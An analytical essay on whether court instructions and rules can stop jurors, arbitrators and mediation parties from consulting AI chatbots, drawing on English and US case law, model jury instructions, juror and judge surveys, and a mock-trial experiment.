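# Can Rules Stop Jurors, Arbitrators and Mediation Parties from Consulting AI?

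## The rule against outside information and its extension to AI

Jurors in common-law countries must decide a case on what they see and hear in the courtroom. Judges tell them not to read about the case, visit the scene, ask a friend or look anything up. A juror who disobeys may cause a mistrial, which ends the trial without a verdict and usually means starting again with new jurors. The juror may also be in contempt of court, which can be punished with a fine or prison. The rule is far older than the internet. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) still cite an 1899 decision on jurors' contact with parties and witnesses, and a 1933 decision on jurors who investigated the facts for themselves.

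A juror can now put a question to an AI chatbot on her phone and get a fluent answer in seconds. Half of Americans said in 2026 that they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to figures in the National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026). Arbitrators and the parties to a mediation can use the same programs. Rules against consulting AI are too new for there to be much evidence of whether they work. Most of what anyone can say about enforcing them has to start with the older ban on looking things up, for which there is a good deal of evidence, including surveys of jurors and prosecutions.

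### Why jurors must keep to the record

The record consists of the evidence, arguments and legal directions that the parties have seen and could answer. Outside information, which courts also call extraneous material, is anything bearing on the case that reaches a decision-maker from outside the record.

In the English case *R v Karakaya* (2005), at least one juror used downloaded material after the jury had retired to consider its verdict. The appeal judges said this violated two linked principles. The first is open justice, which entitles the defendant, the public and everyone responsible for the outcome, including the trial judge, counsel and any appeal court, to know what material the decision-makers considered. The second is that the prosecution and defence must both have "a fair opportunity to address all the material considered by the jury". The Court of Appeal quoted this explanation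 in full in *Rosa Hicks & Ors v R* (2026), which concerned a juror who searched the internet during a trial of climate protesters.

The two can fail separately. If a juror announces after the verdict which article she read the night before, everyone learns what she considered, but the defendant still had no chance to tell her that the article was wrong, out of date, or about somebody else.

Neither principle depends on the outside information being false. In *R v Stuttle* (2025), which the protesters cited in their own appeal, jurors asked to see a rucksack that belonged to the offender. Stuttle denied that he was the offender and that the rucksack was his. Inside, the jurors found a credit card in his partner's name, which nobody else had noticed. The card was real and plainly relevant, and it came from an object in the case. The appeal court still quashed the conviction, because Stuttle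 had had no opportunity to deal with the card. This matters for AI because much of the worry about chatbots concerns their mistakes, and even a chatbot that made none would give a juror information that neither side had seen or could answer.

Jurors may still use what they already know. The Court of Appeal relied on *R v Thompson* (2010), which treats each juror's experience of life and general knowledge as a strength of the system. Its examples of extraneous material are telephone calls into or out of the jury room, papers mistakenly included in the jury's bundle, conversations about the case with relatives or friends, and information from the internet. So a juror who has driven lorries for twenty years may use what she knows about stopping distances, but she breaks the rule if she looks them up during the trial, even if the figure she finds matches the one she remembered. By the same logic,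 something a juror happened to learn from a chatbot last year is general knowledge, but the same answer obtained during the trial is outside information.

### Who decides, and who is bound by what

Jurors are members of the public whom a court summons to decide disputed facts together, under law that the judge supplies. They take an oath, normally give no reasons for their verdict, and must obey the judge's orders about their conduct. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties choose and pay under a contract. Arbitrators decide law as well as fact and usually write a reasoned award, which a court will enforce but can also set aside (annul, or "vacate" in American usage) on narrow grounds. No judge supervises an arbitrator during the case. The limits come from the parties' agreement, the rules of any institution that administers the dispute and the local arbitration statute, and professional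 bodies have begun to add guidelines on AI. Mediators decide nothing. They help the parties negotiate, often in caucus (a private meeting with one side), and only the parties can accept a settlement. A party weighing an offer may take advice from anyone, so the principles in *Karakaya* hardly apply. The restraints on people in a mediation come mostly from the agreement they signed and the law of confidentiality, which can bind the parties as well as the mediator.

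### What counts as consulting AI

From here on, "AI consultation" means giving an AI system a question or material about an undecided case, or reading an AI-written answer about the case. The term covers four situations, which raise different problems.

In the plainest kind of breach, a juror deliberately asks a chatbot a question, such as what the legal standard for negligence is in a personal injury case. This is the same offence as looking up the answer in an older source.

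Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, whether or not the user wants one. A juror in a trial about a drug's side effects might search for the same drug because her mother takes it, and find a summary of its dangers at the top of the page. She would then have read an AI-written answer on a disputed point without asking a chatbot anything, and perhaps without thinking of the trial.

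Phones also have built-in assistants that answer spoken questions and offer to summarise or rewrite whatever is on the screen, and some of this works without an internet connection. A juror who lets the assistant tidy up her trial notes may not think she is consulting anything.

Jurors and arbitrators may also upload case material to a chatbot. An arbitrator might give it the witness statements and ask for a timeline, or a juror might photograph an exhibit and ask what it proves. This sends the material to a company's servers, which is a confidentiality problem in itself. It need not bring in any new facts, since everything the chatbot works on may already be in the record. But the timeline leaves out some events and places others side by side, and the parties never see that selection or have a chance to dispute it. In this respect, the chatbot is more like the friend in *Thompson* with whom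 a juror discusses the case than like a dictionary.

The National Law Review article argues that this is "far more threatening to trial integrity" than ordinary internet research, partly because a chatbot's answer looks more authoritative. A juror who reads Wikipedia probably knows that the page is informal and unverified, whereas a chatbot gives a confident, legal-sounding answer with citations. That answer may ignore whether the case is civil or criminal and which state's law governs it, and it may cite statutes and decisions that do not exist. The article offers no evidence that jurors discount Wikipedia, and a juror who names the state and the kind of case will get a more accurate answer from a chatbot. Models have also improved quickly. The argument from error is therefore the weaker part of the comparison, and it will probably weaken further.

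Other differences do not shrink as the models get better. Everyone who opens a web page sees the same text, whereas a chatbot composes its answer for one user, and the answer varies with the wording of the question. "Was the driver negligent?" and "Why was the driver negligent?" can produce different replies, and a juror who already favors one side is likely to word her question in that side's favor. Even two jurors who look up the same legal term may get different explanations of the law.

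A chatbot's answer is also harder to block before a verdict, and to examine afterwards, than a published article. If a newspaper article threatens the fairness of a trial, a judge in some countries can order the publisher to take it down until the verdict. There is no equivalent order for an answer that does not exist until a juror asks for it. The judges in the climate protesters' appeal could read the articles that the juror had opened. The National Law Review article points out that with a chatbot, it is hard to establish which program the juror used, what the juror asked and what came back. Asking the question again may produce a different answer, so unless the original conversation survives, nobody can say what the parties would have had to respond to.

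### From dictionaries to "online tools"

An admonition is a judge's instruction to jurors about what they must not do during the trial. Older admonitions mostly concerned conversation. A section of California's Code of Civil Procedure, still in force, requires judges who let jurors separate to warn them not to discuss the subject of the trial with anyone or form an opinion too soon. The ban on research developed alongside this warning, in decisions about jurors who had investigated the facts, visited the scene of an accident or run their own experiments. The idea of checking whether jurors obeyed is also old. The notes to the Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), which federal judges use in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, cite a 1974 decision that praised judges for telling jurors, before they went home, that each would have to say on returning whether they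 had obeyed.

The internet forced courts to be more specific. In December 2009 a committee of the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the US federal courts, wrote model instructions on jurors' use of electronic technology, and it revised them in 2012 after a survey of federal trial judges. According to U.S. Courts' *Revised Jury Instructions Hope to Deter Juror Use of Social Media* (2012), nearly all the judges already warned jurors about social media, but they wanted more. The revised instructions had judges repeat the warning before the trial, at the end of each day and at the close of the case, and explain the reasons for the ban and the consequences of a breach, such as a mistrial. They also told jurors to report one another, because the survey had found that jurors' use of social media most often came to light through another juror. The committee's chair, Judge Julie Robinson,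 said its members believed that more reminders would produce more restraint.

By 2020 the list of platforms was out of date, and the committee had begun to worry about accidental exposure. Judge Audrey Fleissig, then its chair, told The Indiana Lawyer, a legal newspaper, that jurors had become more likely to learn about a trial unintentionally, from notifications that popped up on their screens. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020) therefore warn jurors that they might, "through no fault of your own", see pop-ups with information about the case or its legal issues. The instructions require jurors to ignore these, not click through, and tell the judge. At the start of each day the judge may ask every juror, in open court or one by one, about any outside information they have learned or shared, even by accident, much as the 1974 decision had recommended.

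The 2020 text predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention AI. Its passage on pop-ups is still the closest these instructions come to a rule on unrequested AI summaries, though it fits them imperfectly. A user can recognise a pop-up as an interruption and look away, but an AI summary appears where she is looking for her answer, so she has usually read some of it before she can decide not to.

California revised its text most recently, in July 2026. This was the tenth revision of instruction No. 100, the admonition that opens a civil trial, which the Judicial Council of California first issued in 2003. Judges tell jurors to do no research, alone or as a group, and not to "use online tools, dictionaries, the internet, or other reference materials." Jurors also may not contact anyone for help, "such as a family accountant, doctor, or lawyer." The instruction does not use the words "artificial intelligence"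 or "chatbot." According to a note to judges, the technological tools it lists are examples, and judges should consider adding others to suit the case because technology keeps evolving.

The council had no general objection to the term. A year earlier, its task force had proposed a rule of court that explicitly named generative AI and covered "court-related work" (Judicial Council of California, 2025). The council adopted rules on generative AI for judges and court staff, the Missoula Current reported, and courts that allowed their staff to use AI had to have a written policy by that December. California's court staff therefore work under a rule that names generative AI, while jurors are told about online tools.

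Recent federal instructions follow a similar pattern, and none of the bans described here names AI. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a March 2025 model for federal courts in the western states, lists seven platforms, including "X", which it notes was formerly Twitter. It bans research, such as consulting dictionaries, the internet or other reference materials, and tells jurors not to "in any other way try to learn about the case on your own". Judge Karin Immergut's *Final Jury Instructions* (2026), given in May for an assault trial in Oregon, use nearly the same words. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota's *Preliminary Instructions to the Jury* (2026), from a criminal trial in January, forbid research on the internet, in libraries, in newspapers "or in any other way". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Charge to the Jury*,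 a template from one of its judges, lists many devices, services and apps. The Third Circuit's models, updated in March 2026, still give Blackberries and MySpace as examples of smartphones and social networks.

On an ordinary reading, anyone who types a question about the case into an internet chatbot still breaks every one of these instructions. Their exact wording matters in more doubtful cases.

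No. 100 does not clearly cover tools that work offline. In March 2026 the California Lawyers Association (2026) commented on the draft and proposed adding "applications", so that the list would read "online tools, applications, dictionaries, the internet, or other reference materials" and cover applications used "online or offline". The final text does not contain the word. A language model stored on a phone can explain proximate cause without an internet connection. It is neither an online tool nor the internet, and whether it counts as reference material is a legal question that jurors should not have to settle alone. However, the instruction's sentence about looking at places covers online maps and "any other program or device", which would include an offline map.

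The word "applications" would have caused a different problem, since nearly everything a person does on a phone happens in one. A juror who uses the calculator to add up medical bills already in evidence has used an application, and it isn't clear that this should be prohibited. Other texts deal with offline models differently. The federal model of 2020 and the Tennessee template forbid research by means of a phone or computer, whether or not the device has a connection. The Third Circuit defines its ban by purpose: jurors may not use "any other electronic tools" to get information about the case "or to help you decide the case". That last phrase matters most because it covers both the offline model and the juror who uploads an exhibit or has an assistant condense her notes, who could otherwise plausibly say that she had researched nothing.

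Bans on communication are similarly unclear. Under the Californian text, jurors must not use a device "to send or receive any information to or from anyone about this case". A juror who pastes testimony into a chatbot has certainly sent information, but many people would not call a chatbot "anyone", even if it can imitate the family lawyer whom jurors may not telephone. A judge would probably treat the conversation as forbidden research anyway, but the juror may not realise that beforehand.

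For that reason the National Law Review article urges trial lawyers to request instructions that prohibit generative AI by name. Naming it helps, because a juror who has heard the word "chatbot" cannot think that the rule covers only search engines. But lists go stale, as those naming Blackberries and MySpace have, and jurors may assume that whatever is missing is permitted. A clause stating the rule's purpose, with a few current examples, would avoid most of this, and judges can already write one. The Ninth Circuit's *Manual of Model Civil Jury Instructions* (2025) states that its models "are not mandatory", and Judge Fleissig told The Indiana Lawyer that courts were expected to adapt the federal text and add new technology. The models are therefore poor evidence of what jurors in general hear, since some judges may routinely name ChatGPT even if no published model does.

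The reasons that judges give for the ban may matter as much as its scope. Several of these texts include a warning that information on the internet might be wrong or incomplete, usually with a further sentence about evidence that the parties have not tested. Inaccuracy is a fair reason to distrust a stranger's blog, but it may no longer seem to apply to a juror whose chatbot has been right about her taxes and her child's rash. Judge Immergut gave her jurors only the other reason, that a fair trial rests on "the same evidence that each party has had an opportunity to address". This reason, which is the second *Karakaya* principle in plain English, applies however good the chatbot is.

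### Knowledge, compliance, detection, consequence

Better wording can help only to a limited extent, because whether a rule against consulting AI works is four separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

Knowledge is whether people understand that the rule covers what they are about to do. This is the part that drafting can improve. Compliance is whether they then obey, and the compliance rate is the share of people under a rule who do so, whether or not anyone checks. People can understand a rule and still break it. In the protesters' appeal, the juror searched even though, the Court of Appeal found, he was "well aware of the strict rule against research" and the reason for it. The trial judge had repeated the warning throughout the trial, and every juror had received a leaflet on the rules with a picture of a prison gate.

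A breach is detected when the court or institution learns of it, and the detection rate is the share of breaches that are detected. Judges often speak about compliance when they know only about detected breaches. Jon DeGuilio, then chief judge of a federal court in Indiana, told The Indiana Lawyer that he knew of no violation in any trial in his district and that jurors were typically careful to comply. His court kept phones away from jurors in the courthouse, but in the evenings, he said, "we rely on their integrity".

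An absence of known breaches is weak evidence that jurors are following the rule. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a judge tries ten cases a year with twelve jurors each, that one juror in ten looks something up, and that one breach in twenty is discovered. That makes twelve breaches a year. The chance that the judge hears of none of them, and so honestly reports no breaches, is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%.

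Consequence covers what happens once a breach is known and whether it does any good. The judge may remove the juror or declare a mistrial. After a verdict, an appeal court may order a new trial, and the juror may face punishment for contempt or, in England, prosecution for a specific offence of juror research. A fine may deter other jurors, but it does not help a party who lost. That party must satisfy the prejudice test, which a court applies to decide whether outside information requires a new trial, and may need to show what a chatbot wrote to the juror.

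## What jurors and judges say about compliance

Most of the evidence on whether jurors obey the rules comes from asking people, because no one observes what jurors type at home. Researchers have questioned jurors, who know what they did but may not want to admit it, and judges and lawyers, who have less reason to hide breaches but know only of those reported to them. Jurors' answers are therefore mainly evidence of whether jurors know and follow the rules, while judges' answers are mainly evidence of whether breaches are detected. All the juror surveys described here predate ChatGPT.

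### Whether jurors understand the ban

Cheryl Thomas, a professor at University College London (UCL), has questioned real jurors in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. The Contempt of Court Act 1981 protects only jurors' deliberations, as The Guardian's *Verdict on juries* explained when her 2013 study came out, although many people believed that English law forbade such research. For that study, her team spoke to 239 jurors in 20 London cases immediately after they returned their verdicts.

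*Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rule on internet use* (Thomson Reuters, 2013) reports that 23% of jurors in the sample misunderstood the rule on using the internet. Most of them, 16% of the whole sample, were too cautious and thought they could not use the internet at all during jury service, even to check their email. Another 5% believed there was no restriction, and 2% believed they could look for information about the case as long as it did not influence their judgment. So about 7% held a belief that could lead them to break the rule.

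Around the same time, the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, ran a pilot study. For *Juror and Jury Use of New Media*, Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters collected questionnaires from jurors in 15 civil and criminal trials in five states, and answers from 506 prospective jurors whom the courts had called in but not picked. Two-thirds of the prospective jurors said that researching any aspect of the case online would violate the judge's instructions, 15% thought some kinds of research were allowed, and 20% were not sure.

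That is a much worse result than Thomas's, but the two groups had heard different things. Thomas's jurors had sat through a whole trial. Most of the American judges had mentioned the ban during jury selection, then given the formal admonition only to the people selected. Still, the researchers concluded that a substantial proportion of jurors either could not recall an admonition about new media or wrongly believed that searches were allowed. The lawyers in the same trials had rated the clarity of the instructions on research at 6.8 out of 7.

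Jurors can also fail to take in what they are allowed to do. *Judge, jury and Google* (Horan, 2016) describes a 2012 survey of 296 Australian jurors. Over 90% of them had asked no questions during the trial, though a quarter of that group had wanted to. Some felt uncomfortable asking, but 70% of jurors said they did not know that they could. A juror who is confused about a legal term and thinks she may not ask the judge can easily turn to her phone instead.

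### How many admit to looking something up

Thomas surveyed 668 jurors from 62 trials for her earlier study, *Are Juries Fair?* (Ministry of Justice, 2010), and asked whether they had seen or looked for internet coverage of their own case. In standard trials, 13% said they had seen some and 5% said they had looked for it. In high-profile trials, which lasted at least two weeks and attracted substantial publicity, the figures were 26% and 12%.

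Hannaford-Agor and her co-authors suspected that some jurors who said they had only seen a report had in fact searched for it, though they called this speculation. They put misconduct in standard trials at between 5% and 13%. The upper figure is probably too high, since a juror may well come across coverage of her trial by chance while reading the news. But even the 5% includes only jurors who read coverage of their case, so it leaves out other research, such as looking up the meaning of "recklessness".

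In 2013 Thomas asked about more kinds of research. Of the 239 jurors, 6% said they had looked up legal terms used in the case, 1% had looked up the parties, and 1% had viewed the crime scene on Google Earth, Street View or a similar site. Between 6% and 8% admitted to at least one of the three, depending on how far these groups overlap. The sample was small, so 6% is about 14 people and 1% is two or three.

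The large share for legal terms fits what the American researchers found when they asked prospective jurors what they would have liked to look up. Legal terms came first (44%), followed by the case itself (26%), the parties (23%), the lawyers (20%), the judge (19%), the witnesses (18%) and fellow jurors (7%). Prospective jurors were thus more likely to want help understanding the law they would have to apply than information about the parties, although the rogue juror is popularly pictured digging for the defendant's criminal record. A chatbot can explain legal terms quickly and in as much detail as the user likes.

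Among the jurors who sat in the American trials, 28% said they would have liked to research the case online, and 29% would have liked to communicate about it online. None admitted to doing either, but some admitted to older kinds of misconduct: 10% had discussed the case with other jurors too early, and 6% had talked about it with family or friends, in person or by telephone.

Judges in Illinois obtained similar answers about social media. *More from the #Jury Box* (St. Eve, Burns and Zuckerman, 2014) reports on 583 jurors, 358 from federal court and 225 from state court, who filled in an anonymous form at the end of their service. Nearly all had sat before St. Eve or Burns. Forty-seven jurors (8%) said they had been tempted to communicate about the case through a social network, 520 (89%) said they had not, and 16 gave no answer. Forty-five of the 47 said they had resisted, and the other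 two did not say. Asked what had stopped them, 41 of the 45 mentioned the judge's instruction, and one juror wrote "JAIL".

The juror survey offers only modest support for its authors' conclusion that instructions are the most effective tool against this kind of misconduct. Every juror surveyed had heard a social-media instruction, so there was no comparison group of jurors who hadn't. The questions were also about communication, and the temptation to communicate differs from the temptation to do research. A juror who posts about a trial gets attention from her friends and risks one of them reporting her. Looking something up is private, and she may think of it as part of doing the job well.

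### What self-report can show

The Illinois form asked jurors whether they were tempted to communicate about the case and then, "If so, what prevented you from doing so?" A juror who had given in to the temptation would have had to reject the question's premise in writing, on a form the court had handed her, and nobody did. Because the form never asked directly whether anyone had gone ahead, the answers from the 45 who resisted are better evidence of why jurors obey than of how many do.

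Jurors may be afraid to admit misconduct even when asked directly. In the American pilot, jurors answered after the verdict but before the judge had released them. The forms were anonymous, and each juror sealed her own in an envelope. The judges and lawyers waived any right to see the answers, and a federal regulation barred anyone from using them in court without the juror's written consent. The researchers still worried that some jurors might be reluctant to disclose misconduct "while they are under the control of the trial judge", and they recommended a second survey that would find former jurors independently of any trial.

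The researchers took some comfort from jurors' admissions of premature discussion, reasoning that jurors who confessed to that were probably being candid in general. This is not very convincing, because chatting about the case at lunch feels like a small lapse, while the judges, whom the study describes as "acutely concerned" about new media, warned jurors about it specifically and often. Jurors may well admit the small offence and keep quiet about the one the judge kept bringing up. The researchers acknowledged that the repeated warnings might have reduced misconduct, or only made jurors less likely to disclose it.

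The finding of no online misconduct is also weak because the sample was small. Sixteen jurors admitted to forbidden conversations, which, given the percentages, means that between 100 and 160 people answered. If everyone in a sample of *n* truthfully answers no, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by the usual 95% standard. Here, that upper limit is between 2% and 3%.

Admitting to research has become riskier for jurors in England since Thomas did her first two surveys. A juror who researched her case could already go to prison for contempt, and one received six months in 2012. In 2015, following a recommendation in the Law Commission's *Contempt of court* project, Parliament made such research a specific criminal offence, so a juror who ticks "yes" on a questionnaire today is confessing to a crime. Untruthful answers are a much bigger worry than refusals. In later UCL research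 on jurors' beliefs about rape, 1,175 of 1,177 jurors took part, according to Tuckers Solicitors' *Monitoring the myths around Rape*.

Jurors have good reasons to hide a breach and hardly any reason to invent one, so the rate they admit to should be read as a minimum for the jurors who answered. It is not a minimum for jurors in general, because Thomas's 2013 figures come from 20 London trials, and another 20 might have produced a lower rate. Warnings to jurors have also become stronger in the more than ten years since she asked, which may have improved behaviour.

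### From one juror to a jury of twelve

A rule that 94% of people obey may still not protect a party to a trial, because the party depends on all the jurors, and one of them may be enough to bring outside information into the jury room.

If a share *p* of jurors look something up, the chance that a given juror does not is 1 − *p*. If jurors act independently, the chance that none of the 12 does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 12 times, and the chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^12. Applied to the admissions in Thomas's surveys, the formula gives these results:

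| What jurors admitted | Share of jurors | Juries of 12 with at least one such juror |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the parties (2013) | 1% | 11% |
| Looking for coverage of a standard trial (2010) | 5% | 46% |
| Looking up legal terms (2013) | 6% | 52% |
| Looking for coverage of a high-profile trial (2010) | 12% | 78% |

So a compliance rate of 94% would leave about half of all 12-person juries with a member who had looked up a legal term. This estimate is rough because it rests on 14 admissions among 239 jurors. The lookup rate among similar jurors could plausibly be between 3.5% and 9.5%, which would mean that between about 35% and 70% of juries were affected. Smaller juries, common in American civil cases, would be affected less often. If 6% of jurors looked up a term, about 31% of six-person juries would include at least one who did.

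The formula depends heavily on the assumption that jurors act independently, and they don't. All 12 sit through the same trial. If it is long, confusing or heavily covered in the news, all of them are more tempted than usual to do research, and in the American pilot jurors in more complex trials did express more interest in doing so. Jurors also influence one another. Once one has told the others what she found on Google, the next may feel foolish for holding back. Hannaford-Agor and her co-authors mention a federal drug trial in Florida in which the judge discovered that one juror had researched the case. When the judge questioned the other 11, eight admitted doing the same. If jurors acted independently and 6% of them did research, the chance of finding nine or more researchers on one jury would be about two in a billion.

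With this kind of clustering, fewer juries are affected, but each affected jury has more researchers on it. Suppose nobody looks anything up in half of all trials, and 12% of jurors do in the other half. The overall rate is still 6%, but the share of juries with at least one researcher falls from 52% to 39%. In Thomas's sample of 20 juries, about 14 people had looked up legal terms. If jurors acted independently, we would expect those 14 to be spread over ten or eleven juries, but they could have sat on as few as two juries or as many as 14.

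Dependence between jurors can also work the other way. If one juror looks up "reasonable doubt" and reads the definition aloud, the other 11 no longer need to. The share of jurors who do research stays low, but everyone hears the outside information. A survey that counts only the jurors who searched will miss this, so it would help to ask whether anyone on their jury had brought in outside information. Hannaford-Agor and her co-authors thought that jurors might be franker about each other's misconduct than about their own.

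### What judges and lawyers notice

Judges report far less. Meghan Dunn of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed 952 federal trial judges for *Jurors’ Use of Social Media During Trials and Deliberations* (Dunn, 2011). Of the 508 who replied, 30 (6%) had detected a juror using social media to communicate during a trial or deliberations. The survey led the Judicial Conference to revise its model instructions in 2012. Dunn repeated the survey two years later and reported in *Jurors’ and Attorneys’ Use of Social Media During Voir Dire* (Dunn, 2014) that 33 of 494 judges (7%) had detected such use since the first survey.

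This 7% and Thomas's 6% measure different things. Thomas's figure is a share of jurors, while Dunn's is a share of judges, each of whom may have seen many juries. Dunn also asked about communication, not research, and research got into her results more or less by accident. In 2011 nine judges ticked "Google +", a social network that Google had just launched, but their comments strongly suggested that they meant the search engine.

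More importantly, judges can report only the violations they learn about. Dunn warned in both reports that her data did not measure jurors' behaviour. In the second survey, 228 judges commented on how well their preventive measures had worked, and 89% of them said they had no way of knowing whether jurors had broken the ban but assumed full compliance, up from 79% of 187 in 2011. Yet the share of judges who called their measures "very successful" rose from 52% to 68% over the same period.

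A survey of judges can be used to estimate how many jurors break the rule and are caught, but not how many break it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each federal judge held ten jury trials in the two years, with 12 jurors each. For 7% of judges to hear of at least one breach, about one juror in 1,700 would have to break the rule and be found out. That would happen if 6% of jurors broke the rule and courts caught one in a hundred of them, or if one juror in a thousand broke it and courts caught more than half. Telling these possibilities apart requires outside evidence, such as jurors' own admissions.

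Surveys of state judges have the same limitation. Hannaford-Agor and her co-authors cite an earlier one in the pilot report, which included 254 judges from professional organisations. Just under 10% had personally seen a juror use social media or a device such as a smartphone in the courtroom. Brooke Lovett Shilo, a law student, surveyed ten of New Hampshire's 19 sitting Superior Court judges, and three had encountered jurors using the internet or social media. The legal blog post *Small Survey Shows Juror Misconduct Online May Be a Big Problem* (2014) took this as a sign that the federal figures were too low. They may be, but with only ten judges, the 95% confidence interval around that 30% runs from about 7% to 65%.

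The National Center for State Courts ran the largest of these surveys in 2020, reported by Hannaford-Agor, Trochesset and colleagues in *Jurors and New Media*. Its 867 respondents included 451 judges and 376 lawyers. Two hundred respondents had seen at least one incident of juror misconduct involving new media in their own cases, and 91 of those had seen more than one. Yet 41% of respondents thought jurors were likely to misuse new media in any given trial. The authors inferred from this gap that the real risk "may be much smaller" than respondents feared.

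That does not follow, because the survey includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Most of the reported incidents were independent research, which came to light only because the juror shared her findings with other jurors, who told the judge or the lawyers. A juror who did research and kept quiet would not be counted. If the true rate were anywhere near Thomas's 6%, the pessimistic 41% would be roughly right about juries, and three-quarters of judges and lawyers could still go through a career without encountering a case.

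Dunn's judges usually learned of incidents the same way. Of the 27 who said in the second survey how they had found out, 12 had heard from another juror, eight from a lawyer and six from court staff, and one had seen the device. So detection usually depends on the juror telling somebody and that person reporting it. Thomas asked jurors about reporting in 2013. Three-quarters said they would tell the judge or a court official if another juror admitted to finding information about the defendant, and 14% would not have felt comfortable doing anything. They were more willing to report bullying or suspected jury tampering. These jurors were stating their intentions, and most had not faced the choice, so the true rate of reporting is probably lower.

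The Center's survey suggests that long trials account for more than their share of reported breaches. Nineteen percent of the reported incidents came from trials of more than ten days, although only 5% of trials last that long. One-day trials, which are 24% of the total, produced 7% of the incidents. The 5% and 24% figures come from civil trials in 2005, while most of the incidents were in criminal cases, so the exact ratios mean little. Jurors in longer trials have more evenings to look something up, but they also have more days to reveal that they did, so part of the difference may be in detection.

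Most judges and lawyers in this survey thought that jurors know and understand the rules and choose not to follow them. The paper cautions that people who work with the rules every day may overestimate how well jurors understand them, and the juror surveys partly support this. Respondents also suggested that jurors break the rules because they consider the risk of being caught too small to worry about, and these surveys suggest that those jurors are right about the risk.

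Jurors may not be as well behaved as the low figures suggest. *Jury's Still Out on Juror Internet Use*, another post on the same blog, says it "strains credulity" to think people stop using the internet and social media once they become jurors, when 87% of American adults are online. This is a reason to distrust a figure of zero, but it doesn't supply a better one. Jurors are free to use the internet for everything else, so the ban covers only a small part of what they do online, usually for a few days, and they are under oath. When Hannaford-Agor and her co-authors asked prospective jurors about a much stricter rule, no internet use at all until the trial ended, 86% said they could obey it and 14% said they could not.

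### AI and the missing juror survey

No published survey of jurors appears to cover whether they consulted AI. An article in the legal journal Hearsay notes a "dearth of statistical data" in Australia on how often jurors break even the older rule against doing their own research.

Researchers have surveyed judges about their own use of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 (22%) replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of the listed tools in their work. Only 5.4% used one daily and 17% weekly, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), and respondents preferred tools built into legal research platforms to general chatbots. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that many judges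 find these tools useful when they are free to use them, which gives some indication of the temptation, but it didn't measure what people do when a judge has told them not to use AI.

Figures for the general public are a similar kind of evidence. The National Law Review article reports that half of Americans have used a chatbot, but it doesn't name the survey behind that figure. If the figure is right, jurors resemble the population, and courts pick them independently of their chatbot habits, about one in 4,096 juries of 12 would have no chatbot users. Having used a chatbot doesn't mean a juror will use one about the case. But nearly every jury now includes someone who knows how, and the older surveys suggest what that juror would be most likely to ask about.

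The old rates may be too high or too low for AI. A chatbot makes research easier and more rewarding than it was in 2013, when a juror who looked up "joint enterprise" had to read through several pages of results and work out which applied to her. But courts now warn jurors more often and more specifically than they did then. Jurors can also use AI without changing their behaviour, because search results now include AI-written summaries. If 6% of jurors still look up legal terms, many of them are already reading AI-written answers about their cases, and some would truthfully tell a researcher that they had never consulted a chatbot. A survey would have to ask about the summaries separately to count these jurors.

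## Experiments on telling people not to look

Experiments can compare instructions, which the juror surveys could not do, by giving similar people different instructions and counting how many disobey. Very few researchers have done this for jurors' online research, and the main study predates ChatGPT. The direct tests of no-AI rules come from other kinds of work.

### A mock trial with a planted juror

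Carstens Namie (2019), in *Preventing Internet-Based Juror Misconduct*, tested three instructions on 208 psychology students at the University of North Dakota. The students sat in 80 small mock juries and listened to about an hour of narrated transcript from the real murder trial of a Georgia father who had left his two-year-old son in a hot car. The mock trial took two sessions, on average 44 hours apart, so the students had time to look the case up. The experimenter also gave them a reason to, by telling them that the case was controversial and that jurors whose verdict matched the real one would enter a draw for gift cards. A quick search would have turned up the real verdict.

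Each jury heard its instruction at the start and end of both sessions. The first version banned independent research and reference materials in general terms, without mentioning the internet. The second used the federal model wording, with an updated list of devices and websites, and gave two brief reasons just before deliberation. The third used simpler language and more examples, and it gave reasons and penalties from the start. It told jurors that online material might be unreliable, or that someone might have published it to sway opinion. It also warned that a juror who went online could cause an expensive mistrial and face a fine, jail or the cost of a new trial.

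Students might not admit breaking the rule, so Carstens Namie put a confederate (someone secretly working for the experimenter) on every jury. During deliberation he mentioned he had gone online, let the others respond, and in the larger juries asked whether anyone else had. Afterwards he noted who had admitted going online and who knew facts missing from the transcript. The students also answered a questionnaire about their own conduct.

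| Evidence of online misconduct | General ban (67 students) | Federal wording (62) | Reasons and penalties (79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted it in front of the confederate | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Let slip outside knowledge | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Admitted it on the questionnaire | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one of these | 7 (10.4%) | 6 (9.7%) | 2 (2.5%) |

The dissertation's abstract describes the third instruction as significantly better than both of the others, but the tests are less convincing. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this wide if the instructions worked equally well, was .05 for the comparison with the general ban and .07 for the comparison with the federal wording. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test of the first comparison gives about .08. If one more student in the third group had gone online, its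 one-tailed figure would have risen to about .10. The tests also treat the students as independent, although Carstens Namie assigned the instructions to whole juries, and one student's admission could easily prompt another's.

If the improvement was real, its cause is unclear, because the third instruction differed from the second in its language, examples, reasons and penalties, and also added about three minutes of listening over the two sessions. Even at a rate of 2.5%, about a quarter of 12-person juries would include someone who had gone online, if jurors acted independently.

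The comparison between the first two instructions bears on whether courts should name AI in their admonitions. Adding a list of phones, websites and social networks to a general ban on research made almost no difference, 9.7% against 10.4%. The study was too small to rule out a benefit, since the true difference could be about ten percentage points either way. But there is some reason to expect long lists to help little. A 2017 review of 75 studies of jury instructions by Baguley and colleagues, cited by Carstens Namie, found that jurors applied instructions better when the legal ideas were simpler and there was less supplementary material, while simpler sentences alone did not help. AI may be an exception, because some uses of it are less obviously covered by a ban on research than a Google search, which students in 2019 hardly needed to be told about.

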